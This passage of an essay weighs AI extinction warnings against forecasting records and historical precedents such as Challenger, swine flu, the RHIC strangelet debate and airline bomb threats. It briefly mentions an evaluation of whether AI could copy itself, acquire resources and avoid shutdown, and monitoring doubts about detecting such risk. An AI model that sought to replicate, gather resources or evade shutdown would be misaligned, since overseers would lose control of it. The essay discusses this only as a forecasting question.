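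One of his reasons is that people in the tournament who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, including dangers outside their own field. Knowing about pathogens gives a specialist no particular reason to be gloomier than superforecasters about nuclear war. Clancy infers that something other than specialist knowledge is raising the estimates. It could be the self-selection that Bates suspected among AI experts.

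The participants' backgrounds fit that explanation. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, where extinction risks are a common topic, compared with about 9 percent of the superforecasters. Experts in different fields may therefore have learned the same general outlook from the same people.

However, the correlation between people's estimates of different risks applies to optimists as well as pessimists. Superforecasters gave low figures for AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons, and most of them were not specialists in any of these. The correlation shows that general outlook matters in both groups, but not whose outlook is more accurate. The risks are also partly connected, since someone who expects powerful AI soon has a reason to worry more about engineered pathogens that AI might help design.

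Clancy's argument therefore supports giving expertise less weight more than it supports accepting 0.38 percent. An outsider who took it seriously would assume that the AI specialists' 3 percent partly reflects their temperament, and would look for another way to compare the two groups, such as how accurately they answered questions with known answers.

### Records on questions with answers

The tournament included many short-term questions, partly so that the organisers could make this comparison. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on 38 of them. Overall, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Participants who were more accurate in the short term did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of extinction risk.

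Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent.

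More recent forecasts had the same fault. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 percent by September.

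This is a serious reason to doubt superforecasters on AI. They usually start from a base rate and adjust it cautiously, which works well when the world changes slowly but badly when a trend speeds up. This method also produces low estimates of extinction risk, because humanity has never gone extinct. An outsider who preferred the superforecasters only for their record should now trust them less on AI.

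It does not follow that the experts are right about extinction. A forecast of extinction by AI can be split into two parts:

*P(extinction by AI) = P(very powerful AI) × P(extinction, given very powerful AI)*

Questions about benchmarks and revenue test only the first part. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already put that part at about 90 percent by 2100, so their overall estimate of 0.12 percent implies about 0.13 percent for the second part. If they became certain that very powerful AI was coming, their overall estimate would rise only to 0.13 percent. The concerned group's overall estimate of 20 percent implies about 23 percent for the second part. Almost all of the disagreement is therefore about the second part, and nobody has scored forecasts of it.

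Fast progress could affect the second part by leaving less time to make AI safe, and a sceptic who had counted on several decades of gradual adjustment ought to reconsider. But someone can forecast benchmark scores very well without knowing whether governments would react in time or whether a powerful system would turn against people. The company leaders in Todd's comparison forecast progress most accurately, yet their estimates of the danger range from Altman's "above zero" to Amodei's open alarm.

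More forecasts will soon be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel of scientists, economists, industry leaders and skilled forecasters who answer new questions about AI every month. Such a panel can show who best anticipates AI's abilities and economic effects, but it may not do much to settle the argument about extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their 22 participants which events before 2030 would change their minds. The best question they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups.

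## How often past warnings of catastrophe came true

Nobody can yet score forecasts of extinction by AI, but many older warnings have had time to come true or fail. The share that came true would give an outsider a starting estimate before hearing from any AI expert. But that share depends on which warnings are counted. It would be close to zero for anonymous bomb threats, since nearly all of them are hoaxes, and almost 100% for a list of warnings drawn from famous accidents.

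### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of the precautionary principle often say that it leads governments to regulate imaginary dangers. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature, interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation.

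Hansen and Tickner accepted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions:

- A government had acted against the suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label.
- Later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 percent on a scale used in climate science) that the activity did not pose that risk.

To judge the evidence, they relied on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), then on national reviews, and on journal articles if there was neither. Counting the verdicts in their list of cases gives these totals:

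| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones |
| People raised an alarm but no government acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
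| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Besides saccharin, the false alarms were the American swine flu programme of 1976, the slow approval of food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution.

Four out of 88 is less than 5 percent, but the review decided whether the suspected risk was real in only 32 cases, so this is not the rate at which warnings prove false. Of those 32 warnings, 4 were false, or one in eight. If every unsettled case and every alarm without regulation also turned out to be false, the total would be 47 out of 88, or more than half.

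The conditions also make false alarms hard to find. The vaccine scare was wrong, and fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, but it does not count because no government withdrew the vaccine. Cases on which scientific bodies disagreed usually went into the unsettled group. Safety is also hard to prove, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category for those that probably do not cause cancer. Some verdicts now look doubtful. The list treats the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though American regulators class it as generally safe. A 2024 review commissioned by the WHO found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

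However, critics presumably listed the warnings they thought weakest, so the list should contain more false alarms than a fair sample would. It is better evidence about the critics' judgment than about warnings in general. When they called a danger imaginary and scientists later settled the question, the critics were usually wrong.

Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their list covers only health and environmental hazards, and hardly any of the 88 could have threatened civilisation. An outsider who wants a base rate for catastrophes has to look at individual cases.

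### Challenger and the ozone layer

The *Challenger* engineers had evidence for their warning. In January 1985, on the coldest launch yet, hot gas had leaked past one of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. That July, Roger Boisjoly wrote a memo warning that a failed joint could kill a crew. On the night before the 1986 launch, with far colder weather forecast, he and his colleagues recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F (12°C), as it had been for the January 1985 launch.

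The engineers could not prove their case because gas had also leaked on a warm day and they had no test results for temperatures as low as the forecast. The managers treated the lack of proof as permission to launch. After the accident, NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the joints. The shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two, about 1 in 68. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was close, while management's figure of 1 in 100,000 was too low by a factor of more than 1,000.

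In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss, and manufacturers disputed the theory. The US National Academy of Sciences broadly supported it in 1976, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

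In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. The loss was worse than theory had predicted because chemists had overlooked reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the 1987 Montreal Protocol and later tightened the limits. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone layer over most of the world should return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

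Some critics still called ozone loss a false alarm in 1994, but Hansen and Tickner list it as a real risk. Scientists measured both the damage to the ozone layer and the fall in chlorine after countries stopped making CFCs, so people can be confident that this precaution worked.

### Famine and swine flu

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. Others agreed, including William and Paul Paddock, who had published *Famine 1975!* the year before. Many agricultural scientists were more hopeful, and Norman Borlaug was already breeding wheat with much higher yields. India's wheat harvest grew by more than half between 1965 and 1970. Famines killed several million people in the 1970s, far fewer than Ehrlich had predicted.

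Defenders of a failed warning can often say that it prompted the action that prevented the disaster. This defence does not work for Ehrlich's forecast, because he had said that no programme could prevent the famines. Alarm about population also did harm. In 1976 India sterilised about six million men, many of them under pressure or by force. Ehrlich was only one of many who had urged governments to limit births, but the episode shows that precautions taken in response to a false alarm can harm people as well as cost money.

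The swine flu warning had far more support from experts. Hansen and Tickner describe how 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill in January 1976, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Scientists believed major flu epidemics came about every 11 years, which made one due, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing an epidemic. When President Gerald Ford consulted leading specialists, they voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population.

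The epidemic never came. Officials suspended the programme that December after finding more cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, among vaccinated people than among others. By then, about 40 million of the country's 200 million people had received the vaccine, and officials knew of 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths.

The decision may still have been reasonable. Ford asked Congress for $135 million, while the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination had prevented the whole loss, it would have been worth the money if the chance of a pandemic was above about 2 percent for one as costly as 1957's, or 3.5 percent for one as costly as 1968's. Lawsuits and other costs later raised the total to roughly $225 million, which would raise those thresholds to about 3 and 6 percent, not counting the harm the vaccine did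 to some people.

But the officials could have reduced the harm. One member of the government's advisory committee on vaccines suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread. The director of the Center for Disease Control thought distributing it would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the idea. A British team had given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms. The experts' unanimity may have made such evidence easier to overlook.

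### Y2K and Asilomar

If people take precautions and nothing happens, either the precautions worked or there was little danger. The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is the usual example. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, publicised the danger in a 1993 article, "Doomsday 2000". Programmers agreed that the fault existed but disagreed about whether it would cause a few wrong bills or shut down banks and power stations. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs.

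The Y2K bug caused very few problems. One of the more serious was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and so gave them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy started late, spent much less than the United States and also had few problems. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed. Both are probably partly right. The fault was real, but the late starters' experience suggests that the worst forecasts were exaggerated and some of the money was wasted.

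Biologists faced a less certain danger in the early 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different organisms. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes how Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes cancer into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape from the laboratory and persuaded him to stop. In 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists to suspend certain experiments, and they did, though many disagreed. The next year, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to let most of the research resume under strict rules and to forbid the most dangerous experiments.

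Scientists relaxed many of the rules over the following decades, and the research remained mostly safe. This is better evidence than Y2K provides, because accidents should have become more common as the rules were relaxed if the rules had been preventing disasters. Berg said in 2007 that the scientists had overestimated the risks, but that caution was sensible because they had no data. By his account, the committee had thought there was probably little or no danger, but nobody could rule it out. Asilomar was therefore probably a false alarm about the experiments that later went ahead freely, though the record is weaker evidence about the experiments that were forbidden.

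The precaution did little harm because it mostly delayed research. It also lasted only as long as the scientists thought it was needed, whereas nobody could recover the money spent on Y2K.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists have twice had to consider whether an experiment might destroy the world. In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley about building an atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat more air and spread the reaction around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer took the question seriously enough to travel by train to see Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, calculated that such a reaction was extremely unlikely.

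The fullest surviving analysis is a report that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote in 1946, a year after the first test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain its reasoning:

1. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it.
2. Electrons in very hot air give off X-rays, which carry energy away because the surrounding air is transparent to them.
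3. At every temperature, the air loses energy faster than fusion can supply it.

Teller and his colleagues deliberately overestimated how easily nitrogen fuses, and still found that energy losses would exceed gains. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), says the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at its lowest, which made the physicists slightly uncomfortable. But it fell that far only at temperatures that no planned bomb could reach.

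When the first atomic bomb exploded in the Trinity test in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke write that the physicists therefore could not rule out ignition of the atmosphere. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked another group to repeat the calculation, and it reached essentially the same answer. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the reaction in the 1950s and found it less likely than the 1946 report had assumed.

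The best-known number from this episode comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. AI Impacts points out that, with 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance implies an expected loss of about 7,000 lives.

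Bethe rejected the figure. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his 1976 reply that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He told Horgan in 1991 that Compton had never seen the calculations. The physicist Adrian Kent notes that nobody could derive such a probability from the 1946 report. But Compton lived for three more years and apparently never corrected Buck, so Kent infers that Compton probably did say it.

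Bethe and Compton may have been talking about different things. Bethe was describing the physics, while a figure like Compton's can also allow for a mistake in the calculation. Ord and colleagues think risk estimates should allow for such mistakes. Bomb designers did make a serious mistake in the Castle Bravo test, nine years after Trinity.

People who warn about AI now cite Compton's limit as a standard. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, from If Anyone Builds It, presents the limit as established fact and contrasts it with Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong. But the limit comes from a remark that one journalist reported 14 years later, which is a weak basis for a standard. The contrast in method is better supported, since the physicists could identify one reaction and calculate whether it would spread, while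 AI researchers have no agreed calculation of that kind.

### A collider and 120 expected deaths

The second occasion was the 1999 dispute over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory. This time the alarm came mainly from the public, after press reports about black holes and other disasters. The laboratory's director asked a group of physicists to assess the danger, and a group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, made its own assessment. Both focused mainly on *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of strange matter that people feared would convert the planet into more of the same. The physicists thought there were convincing theoretical reasons why the collider could not produce dangerous strangelets.

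They also looked for evidence that did not depend entirely on theory. Particles from space have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, and if such collisions often made dangerous strangelets, they would have destroyed the Moon. The CERN group used a similar argument about exploding stars. It concluded that the chance of a sudden catastrophe over the collider's planned ten years of operation was below 2 in 100 million, and called this a "safe and stringent upper bound".

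Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that bound by the six billion people then alive and got up to 120 expected deaths. Under the Brookhaven group's most cautious assumptions, the bound was 1 in 100,000, or up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent argued that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public, and that a bound allowing an equally bad risk cannot be reassuring by itself.

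Kent stresses that an upper bound on a risk is not an estimate of it. The true risk was probably zero. Similarly, if a scanner can find any bomb heavier than a kilogram, a clear scan shows that any bomb on the plane weighs no more than that, but it gives no reason to think there is a bomb. Kent criticised the claim that the bounds were enough on their own, and he did not examine the theoretical arguments.

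Some of the physicists' reassurances were wrong. The CERN group wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but its bound on the risk was 2 in 100 million for every ten years of running, which allowed for one expected catastrophe over that time. The Brookhaven group at first wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". It removed the phrase after Kent objected, and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

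In a note added in 2015, Kent explained why the Moon's survival proves little. The Brookhaven bounds assume a level of danger at which the Moon would have met an average of one deadly strangelet in its lifetime. It would then have had a 37 percent chance of meeting none, so its survival would not be surprising. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the average would have to be three, and the most cautious bound would then be 3 in 100,000, or 180,000 expected deaths.

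Kent used British rules on radioactive waste as a guide to how small the risk should have been. The rules required the yearly chance of certain accidents, which would typically kill only a few people, to be below one in a million. Scaling that limit in proportion to six billion deaths gives about one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) per year. Kent reached a limit of 1 in 10²² by also counting future generations.

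Critics objected that these limits ignored the benefits of research and would forbid almost everything. The leader of the CERN panel called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Others suggested that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, which Kent put at roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that people cannot avoid the asteroid risk, and that this does not entitle anyone to impose a risk that could be avoided. He granted that benefits could justify some risk, but said the laboratories, which had called the danger negligible, had not made that case.

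Tegmark and Bostrom's later upper bound of one in a trillion per year reduces the expected loss over ten years to less than 0.06 of a life. That answers Kent's main complaint, although the bound is still 1,000 times higher than the looser of his two limits. RHIC ran from the summer of 2000 until 6 February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). Its safe operation adds almost nothing to the argument about small risks, because the world would have had a 99.999% chance of surviving even if the total risk had been 1 in 100,000.

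### What survival can prove

Humanity's survival so far limits how large the risk of extinction can have been, but it does not show that the base rate is zero, as some sceptics claim. The limit depends on the length of the record, which is about 300,000 years. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 100,000, humans would have had only about a 5 percent chance of lasting that long. The risk of extinction from natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes is therefore probably below 1 in 100,000 per year, or about 1 in 1,000 per century.

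The record is much shorter for dangers that people have created. If nuclear weapons had carried a 1 percent risk of extinction every year since 1945, humanity would still have had a 44 percent chance of reaching 2026, so its survival does not rule out a risk of that size. There is no record for AI that is far more capable than people.

Other reference classes give different estimates. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests an extinction risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. But that rate may not apply to humans, who can defend themselves against a changing climate better than most species could, but can also build bombs.

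The record of past warnings is also subject to *survival bias*. Nobody can observe their own extinction, so everyone who checks the record will find that their species has survived. Suppose the inhabitants of 1,000 planets develop a safe technology, and those of another 1,000 develop one that destroys 900 of their planets. The 1,100 planets that remain all have perfect safety records, so the inhabitants of the 100 that survived the dangerous technology could easily conclude that it was safe.

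Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. On one view, survivors would find a clean record whichever technology they had, so the record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and they should still think the two kinds equally likely. On another view, they should reason as though they had been picked at random from all the survivors. Of the 1,100 surviving planets, 1,000 have the safe technology, so survival should raise their confidence that theirs is safe from 50 to about 91 percent.

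AI Impacts suspects that survival bias weakens part of the Brookhaven safety report, which treated the survival of our region of space as evidence that a collider could not trigger its collapse. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this bias by considering when the Earth formed. If something often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before much of the destruction. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters are rare.

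Survival bias does not hide disasters that leave survivors. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's population, and survivors recorded it. People can therefore use wars, plagues and near misses to estimate how often terrible things happen, but they still have to guess how much more likely a smaller disaster is than extinction.

### Failed doomsday forecasts

Sceptics can accept all this and still point to many people who confidently predicted disaster and were wrong. Followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and the broadcaster Harold Camping announced that the world would end in 2011. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues also named a date, partly in jest, in a *Science* paper called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a curve to past population growth that reached infinity on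 that day. The date passed last month with a little over eight billion people alive.

Survival bias does not explain most of these failed forecasts. If Ehrlich had been right, for example, billions of people would still have survived to confirm it. The number of failed forecasts suggests that some people predict disaster whatever the evidence, and by Bayes' rule a warning from such a person should hardly change anyone's mind.

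That is a good argument for ignoring preachers who set a date for the end of the world. It is harder to apply to specialists who describe a danger in their own field, and there are few comparable cases. AI Impacts found only five cases in which scientists considered whether their research might end the world or do comparable harm: Trinity, recombinant DNA, RHIC, sending messages to extraterrestrials, and AI. In the three older cases that seem settled, the feared disaster did not happen. But if one in six such warnings were correct, three in a row would still prove false 58 percent of the time. The record also cannot include a warning that came true by ending the world, because nobody would be left to count it.

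The cases also differ in how many experts were worried. Hardly any physicists expected RHIC to destroy the Earth, and the scientists at Trinity largely dismissed the danger once they had done the calculation. Many AI researchers remain worried after years of argument, so RHIC and Trinity are a poor guide to AI. Widespread worry does not show that the AI researchers are right, however, since the experts who advised Ford on swine flu were unanimous and wrong.

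Finally, most of the famous failures were predictions that something would definitely happen. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within a decade also gives a 90 percent chance of no catastrophe. If humanity survives to 2036, Evan Hubinger's estimate will look a little less plausible, but it will not have failed in the way Ehrlich's prediction did.

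## How airlines handle bomb threats and where the comparison fails

Bomb threats against aircraft are much easier to count than warnings of global catastrophe. The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990), which studied the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, reported 6,322 bomb threats against American aircraft from 1980 to 1989, none of them real. Emptying a plane after every threat would disrupt hundreds of flights a year, so airlines grade each threat and respond to some more strongly than others.

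### Who grades a threat and what follows

Airlines grade a bomb threat by how specific and credible it is. OPSGROUP's *Bomb Onboard*, a guide for people who operate flights, describes a typical system. A threat that the operator finds credible is *red* if it names a particular target or comes from a known terrorist group. A vague threat, such as a handwritten note in an aircraft toilet, is *green*. OPSGROUP advises crews to take even a green threat seriously. If the plane is on the ground, the safest response is to get everyone off and search it. In the air, the crew can search the cabin while the pilots decide whether to divert.

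In India, a Bomb Threat Assessment Committee at each airport decides whether a threat is "specific", meaning serious, or "non-specific", meaning a probable hoax. According to The Tribune, its members come from the aviation security regulator, the force that guards airports, the local police, the airport operator and the airline.

American air traffic controllers make a similar distinction. Under the rules copied on PointSixtyFive, they treat a general threat as suspicious activity, but if someone threatens a particular aircraft, they warn the pilot and offer the help of an explosives expert.

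In 1989 American officials told the Senate that they would strongly recommend cancelling a flight if a threat was specific and credible and security measures could not counter it. If an American airline refused, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would cancel the flight itself. The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism found that the FAA had never needed to use that power, because airlines had agreed to the cancellations it recommended.

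### India's hoaxes of October 2024

Airlines operating in India received 4 hoax threats in 2020, 2 in 2021, 13 in 2022 and 71 in 2023, according to The Tribune's *Hoax bomb threats to airlines see massive increase*. In 2024 they received 728, India's Ministry of Civil Aviation told parliament in *Bomb Threat Calls to Various Airlines Across the Country* (2025). IndiGo received 216 of these. Police arrested 13 people that year.

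DT Next (2024) reported a higher official count of 999 hoaxes from January to 14 November, 666 of them in October. The BBC's *Indian airlines hit by nearly 1,000 hoax bomb threats* says that count covers airports as well as airlines, which may explain the difference. More than 500 of the threats came in the last two weeks of October, mostly from anonymous accounts on X. The ministry's *Establishment of New Protocols for Airline Security* (2024) says officials found no real threat at any Indian airport or on any aircraft.

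When a member of parliament asked how much money the airlines had lost, the ministry gave no figure. At the $200,000 per search assumed earlier, searching a plane after each of the 728 threats would have cost about $146 million.

The government responded by changing how committees grade threats. As Kumar (2024) reported in *Bomb Threat Assessment Committee set up*, committees now must establish who made a threat, whether that person belongs to a terrorist or banned organisation, and what the motive was. If someone posts a threat on social media without any rationale, the committee classes it as non-specific, to spare passengers and crew. The Week's *BTAC protocols tweaked in wake of hoax bomb flurry to airlines* (2024) reported that committees put 30 threats in that category on one Monday.

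Committees also began meeting by video link, which sped up their decisions. At the same time, according to the ministry's *Bomb Threats to Flights* (2024), the regulator ordered 10 percent secondary checks at the aircraft steps on all flights and closer surveillance of cargo. So India responded less strongly to individual threats that carried little information, while adding modest precautions that applied whether or not any threat was real.

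### When a search is worth its cost

With the earlier figures, a $200,000 search to prevent a $2 billion loss just breaks even when 1 threat in 10,000 is real. Suppose a threat includes details that are 50 times as common in real threats as in hoaxes. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is real rise from 1:9,999 to 50:9,999, a probability of about 1 in 200. The expected loss is then about $10 million, 50 times the cost of the search. Even if the assumed base rate were ten times too high, the airline should still search. If the message is instead vague in a way that is ten times as common in hoaxes as in real threats, the probability falls to about 1 in 100,000 and the expected loss to about $20,000, which justifies only a much cheaper check.

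The American record is consistent with the assumed base rate but does not establish it. The chance that 6,322 threats would include no real ones is about 53 percent if 1 threat in 10,000 is real, and about 4 percent if 1 in 2,000 is. So the true rate is probably below 1 in 2,000, but it could still be high enough to justify a search after every threat. The commission also pointed out that nobody could tell how many attacks the extra security had deterred.

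A likelihood ratio of 50 also depends on how hoaxers behave. If they learn that officials take flight numbers seriously, they will include them, and the ratio will fall towards 1. In two weeks of October 2024, people threatened about 510 flights, so naming a flight can't have been strong evidence of a bomb. A link to a terrorist organisation is harder to fake, so the committees have good reason to check for one.

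### The Helsinki warning

On 5 December 1988, an anonymous man telephoned the American embassy in Helsinki and said that within two weeks a Finnish woman would carry a bomb onto a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States. He named two people with ties to the Abu Nidal terrorist group. The FAA sent airlines a bulletin about the threat two days later, before anyone had fully assessed it. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the bulletin barred airlines from making the threat public.

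By 10 December the Finnish police had concluded that the threat was not credible. It closely resembled earlier calls to the Israeli embassy in Helsinki. Senior American officials agreed but did not tell the FAA, because they feared that airlines would take the news as a signal to relax.

On 21 December a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103, which had started in Frankfurt, over Lockerbie, Scotland. It killed all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. The bombing came 16 days after the call and two days after the caller's deadline. Every government that investigated the call concluded that it was unrelated to the bombing, and the commission found no evidence to the contrary.

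A less specific warning turned out to be more relevant. In October 1988 West German police raided a Palestinian militant group and found a bomb hidden in a Toshiba radio cassette player. On 18 November the FAA described the device to airlines, warned that X-rays would probably miss it, and urged them to match every checked bag to a passenger. The FAA could not say which airline or flight was in danger.

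The Lockerbie bomb was also in a radio cassette player, inside a suitcase in the hold. Pan Am had responded to the Helsinki call by introducing special screening for Finnish women, but at Frankfurt it was no longer matching bags from other airlines to passengers, only X-raying them. Its records suggest that Flight 103 might have carried one such bag whose owner was not on board. The commission concluded that stricter matching could have stopped an unaccompanied bag, though it could not say with certainty that any particular measure would have prevented the bombing.

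An airline that receives a specific threat knows where to look, which makes the search easier, but the threat may be false. The FAA's November bulletin named no target, but it was based on a real bomb that police had taken apart. People who warn about AI usually cannot say when or how a catastrophe would happen either. Their warnings deserve the same attention as that bulletin only to the extent that comparable physical evidence supports them, such as tests showing what existing systems can do.

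### Whether passengers really stay away

Anyone using the plane argument assumes that people who hear a warning will refuse to board. In December 1988 the American embassy in Moscow posted the Helsinki warning on its notice boards, where about 2,000 Americans in the city could have read it. The commission found only one person who changed travel plans because of it. Two other American civilians who had at least heard about the threat boarded Flight 103. Many people believed that the government had warned only its own staff. *Pan Am 103 and the Birth of No Double Standard* (American Diplomacy, 2023) traces the later policy against such selective warnings to this episode.

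Passengers behaved very differently a year later, when Northwest Airlines told the public about an anonymous threat against Flight 51 from Paris to Detroit on 30 December 1989. The airline let ticket holders switch flights without penalty, and only a small fraction of the about 130 people with reservations flew. The plane landed safely.

The Northwest threat concerned one flight, which passengers could avoid with almost no inconvenience. The Helsinki threat covered every Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States for two weeks, and federal rules made it hard for government employees in Moscow to choose another airline. The Northwest case supports the intuition behind the plane argument, but the Helsinki case suggests that the intuition depends on having a convenient alternative.

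### Five differences between a plane and a new technology

A passenger who stays on the ground loses a few hours, while a society that stops developing a technology loses whatever that technology would have provided, which for AI might include treatments for fatal diseases. This weakens the case for a long halt much more than the case for a few weeks of testing, since the loss from such a short delay is about as small, relative to what is at stake, as the loss from taking a later flight.

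Searching a plane can settle whether it carries a bomb, and then the plane can leave. Nobody has a comparable search for AI. METR, for example, doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher than the company reported. The lack of such a search weakens the case for waiting until experts declare AI safe, because they might never be able to. But it strengthens the case for funding better tests, and it means that people who go ahead with AI do so without the reassurance a search would give.

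Airlines can estimate a base rate from thousands of past threats, but no such record exists for AI far more capable than people. This strengthens the case for investigating, because nobody can use a base rate to dismiss a warning about AI, as a committee can with an anonymous post. It weakens the case for very expensive precautions, because their supporters have to show, without a record, that the risk exceeds a high threshold.

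The record of hoaxes is a poor guide to expert warnings, because most people who send bomb threats hide their identity and have never examined the aircraft. The worried engineers in the analogy are more like members of the Indian committee. If two of its five members thought there was a bomb on board, few passengers would be reassured that the airline had received 216 hoaxes that year.

Northwest's passengers could decide whether to fly. The 11 people who died on the ground at Lockerbie had no choice, and everyone on Earth would be in their position if AI caused a global catastrophe. This strengthens the case for precaution, since people usually accept less risk when others impose it on them. But a government that delays AI also imposes a risk on patients who would gladly accept the danger in return for a cure.

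Finally, when an airline cancels a flight, no competitor puts the passengers on an equally dangerous plane, but if one AI company stops building a system, its rivals may build it a few months later. Suppose a pause would remove the whole risk if everyone joined, but only a tenth of it if one company paused alone. The probability of catastrophe needed to justify pausing would then be ten times as high for the lone company, if it lost as much by pausing. This weakens the case for pausing alone and gives companies and governments a reason to seek a joint agreement.

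### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks comparisons of this kind leave out the danger of doing nothing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to heart surgery rather than Russian roulette. The patient will die within months without the operation, which might kill them at once but offers many more years of life. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them.

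The simplest version of the argument assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeded, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If it failed, everyone would die immediately. When the probability of failure is *x*, launching superintelligence increases life expectancy if

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*,

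which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, for an average of 60, the limit would be about 33 percent.

A launch can also be delayed while researchers reduce the risk, so Bostrom asks how long to wait. Suppose the risk starts at 10 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting one year then lowers it from 10 to 9 percent. But Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of people die of other causes each year, so launching at once is best. If the risk started at 20 percent, the best delay would be about eight months, and at 50 percent it would be about nine years.

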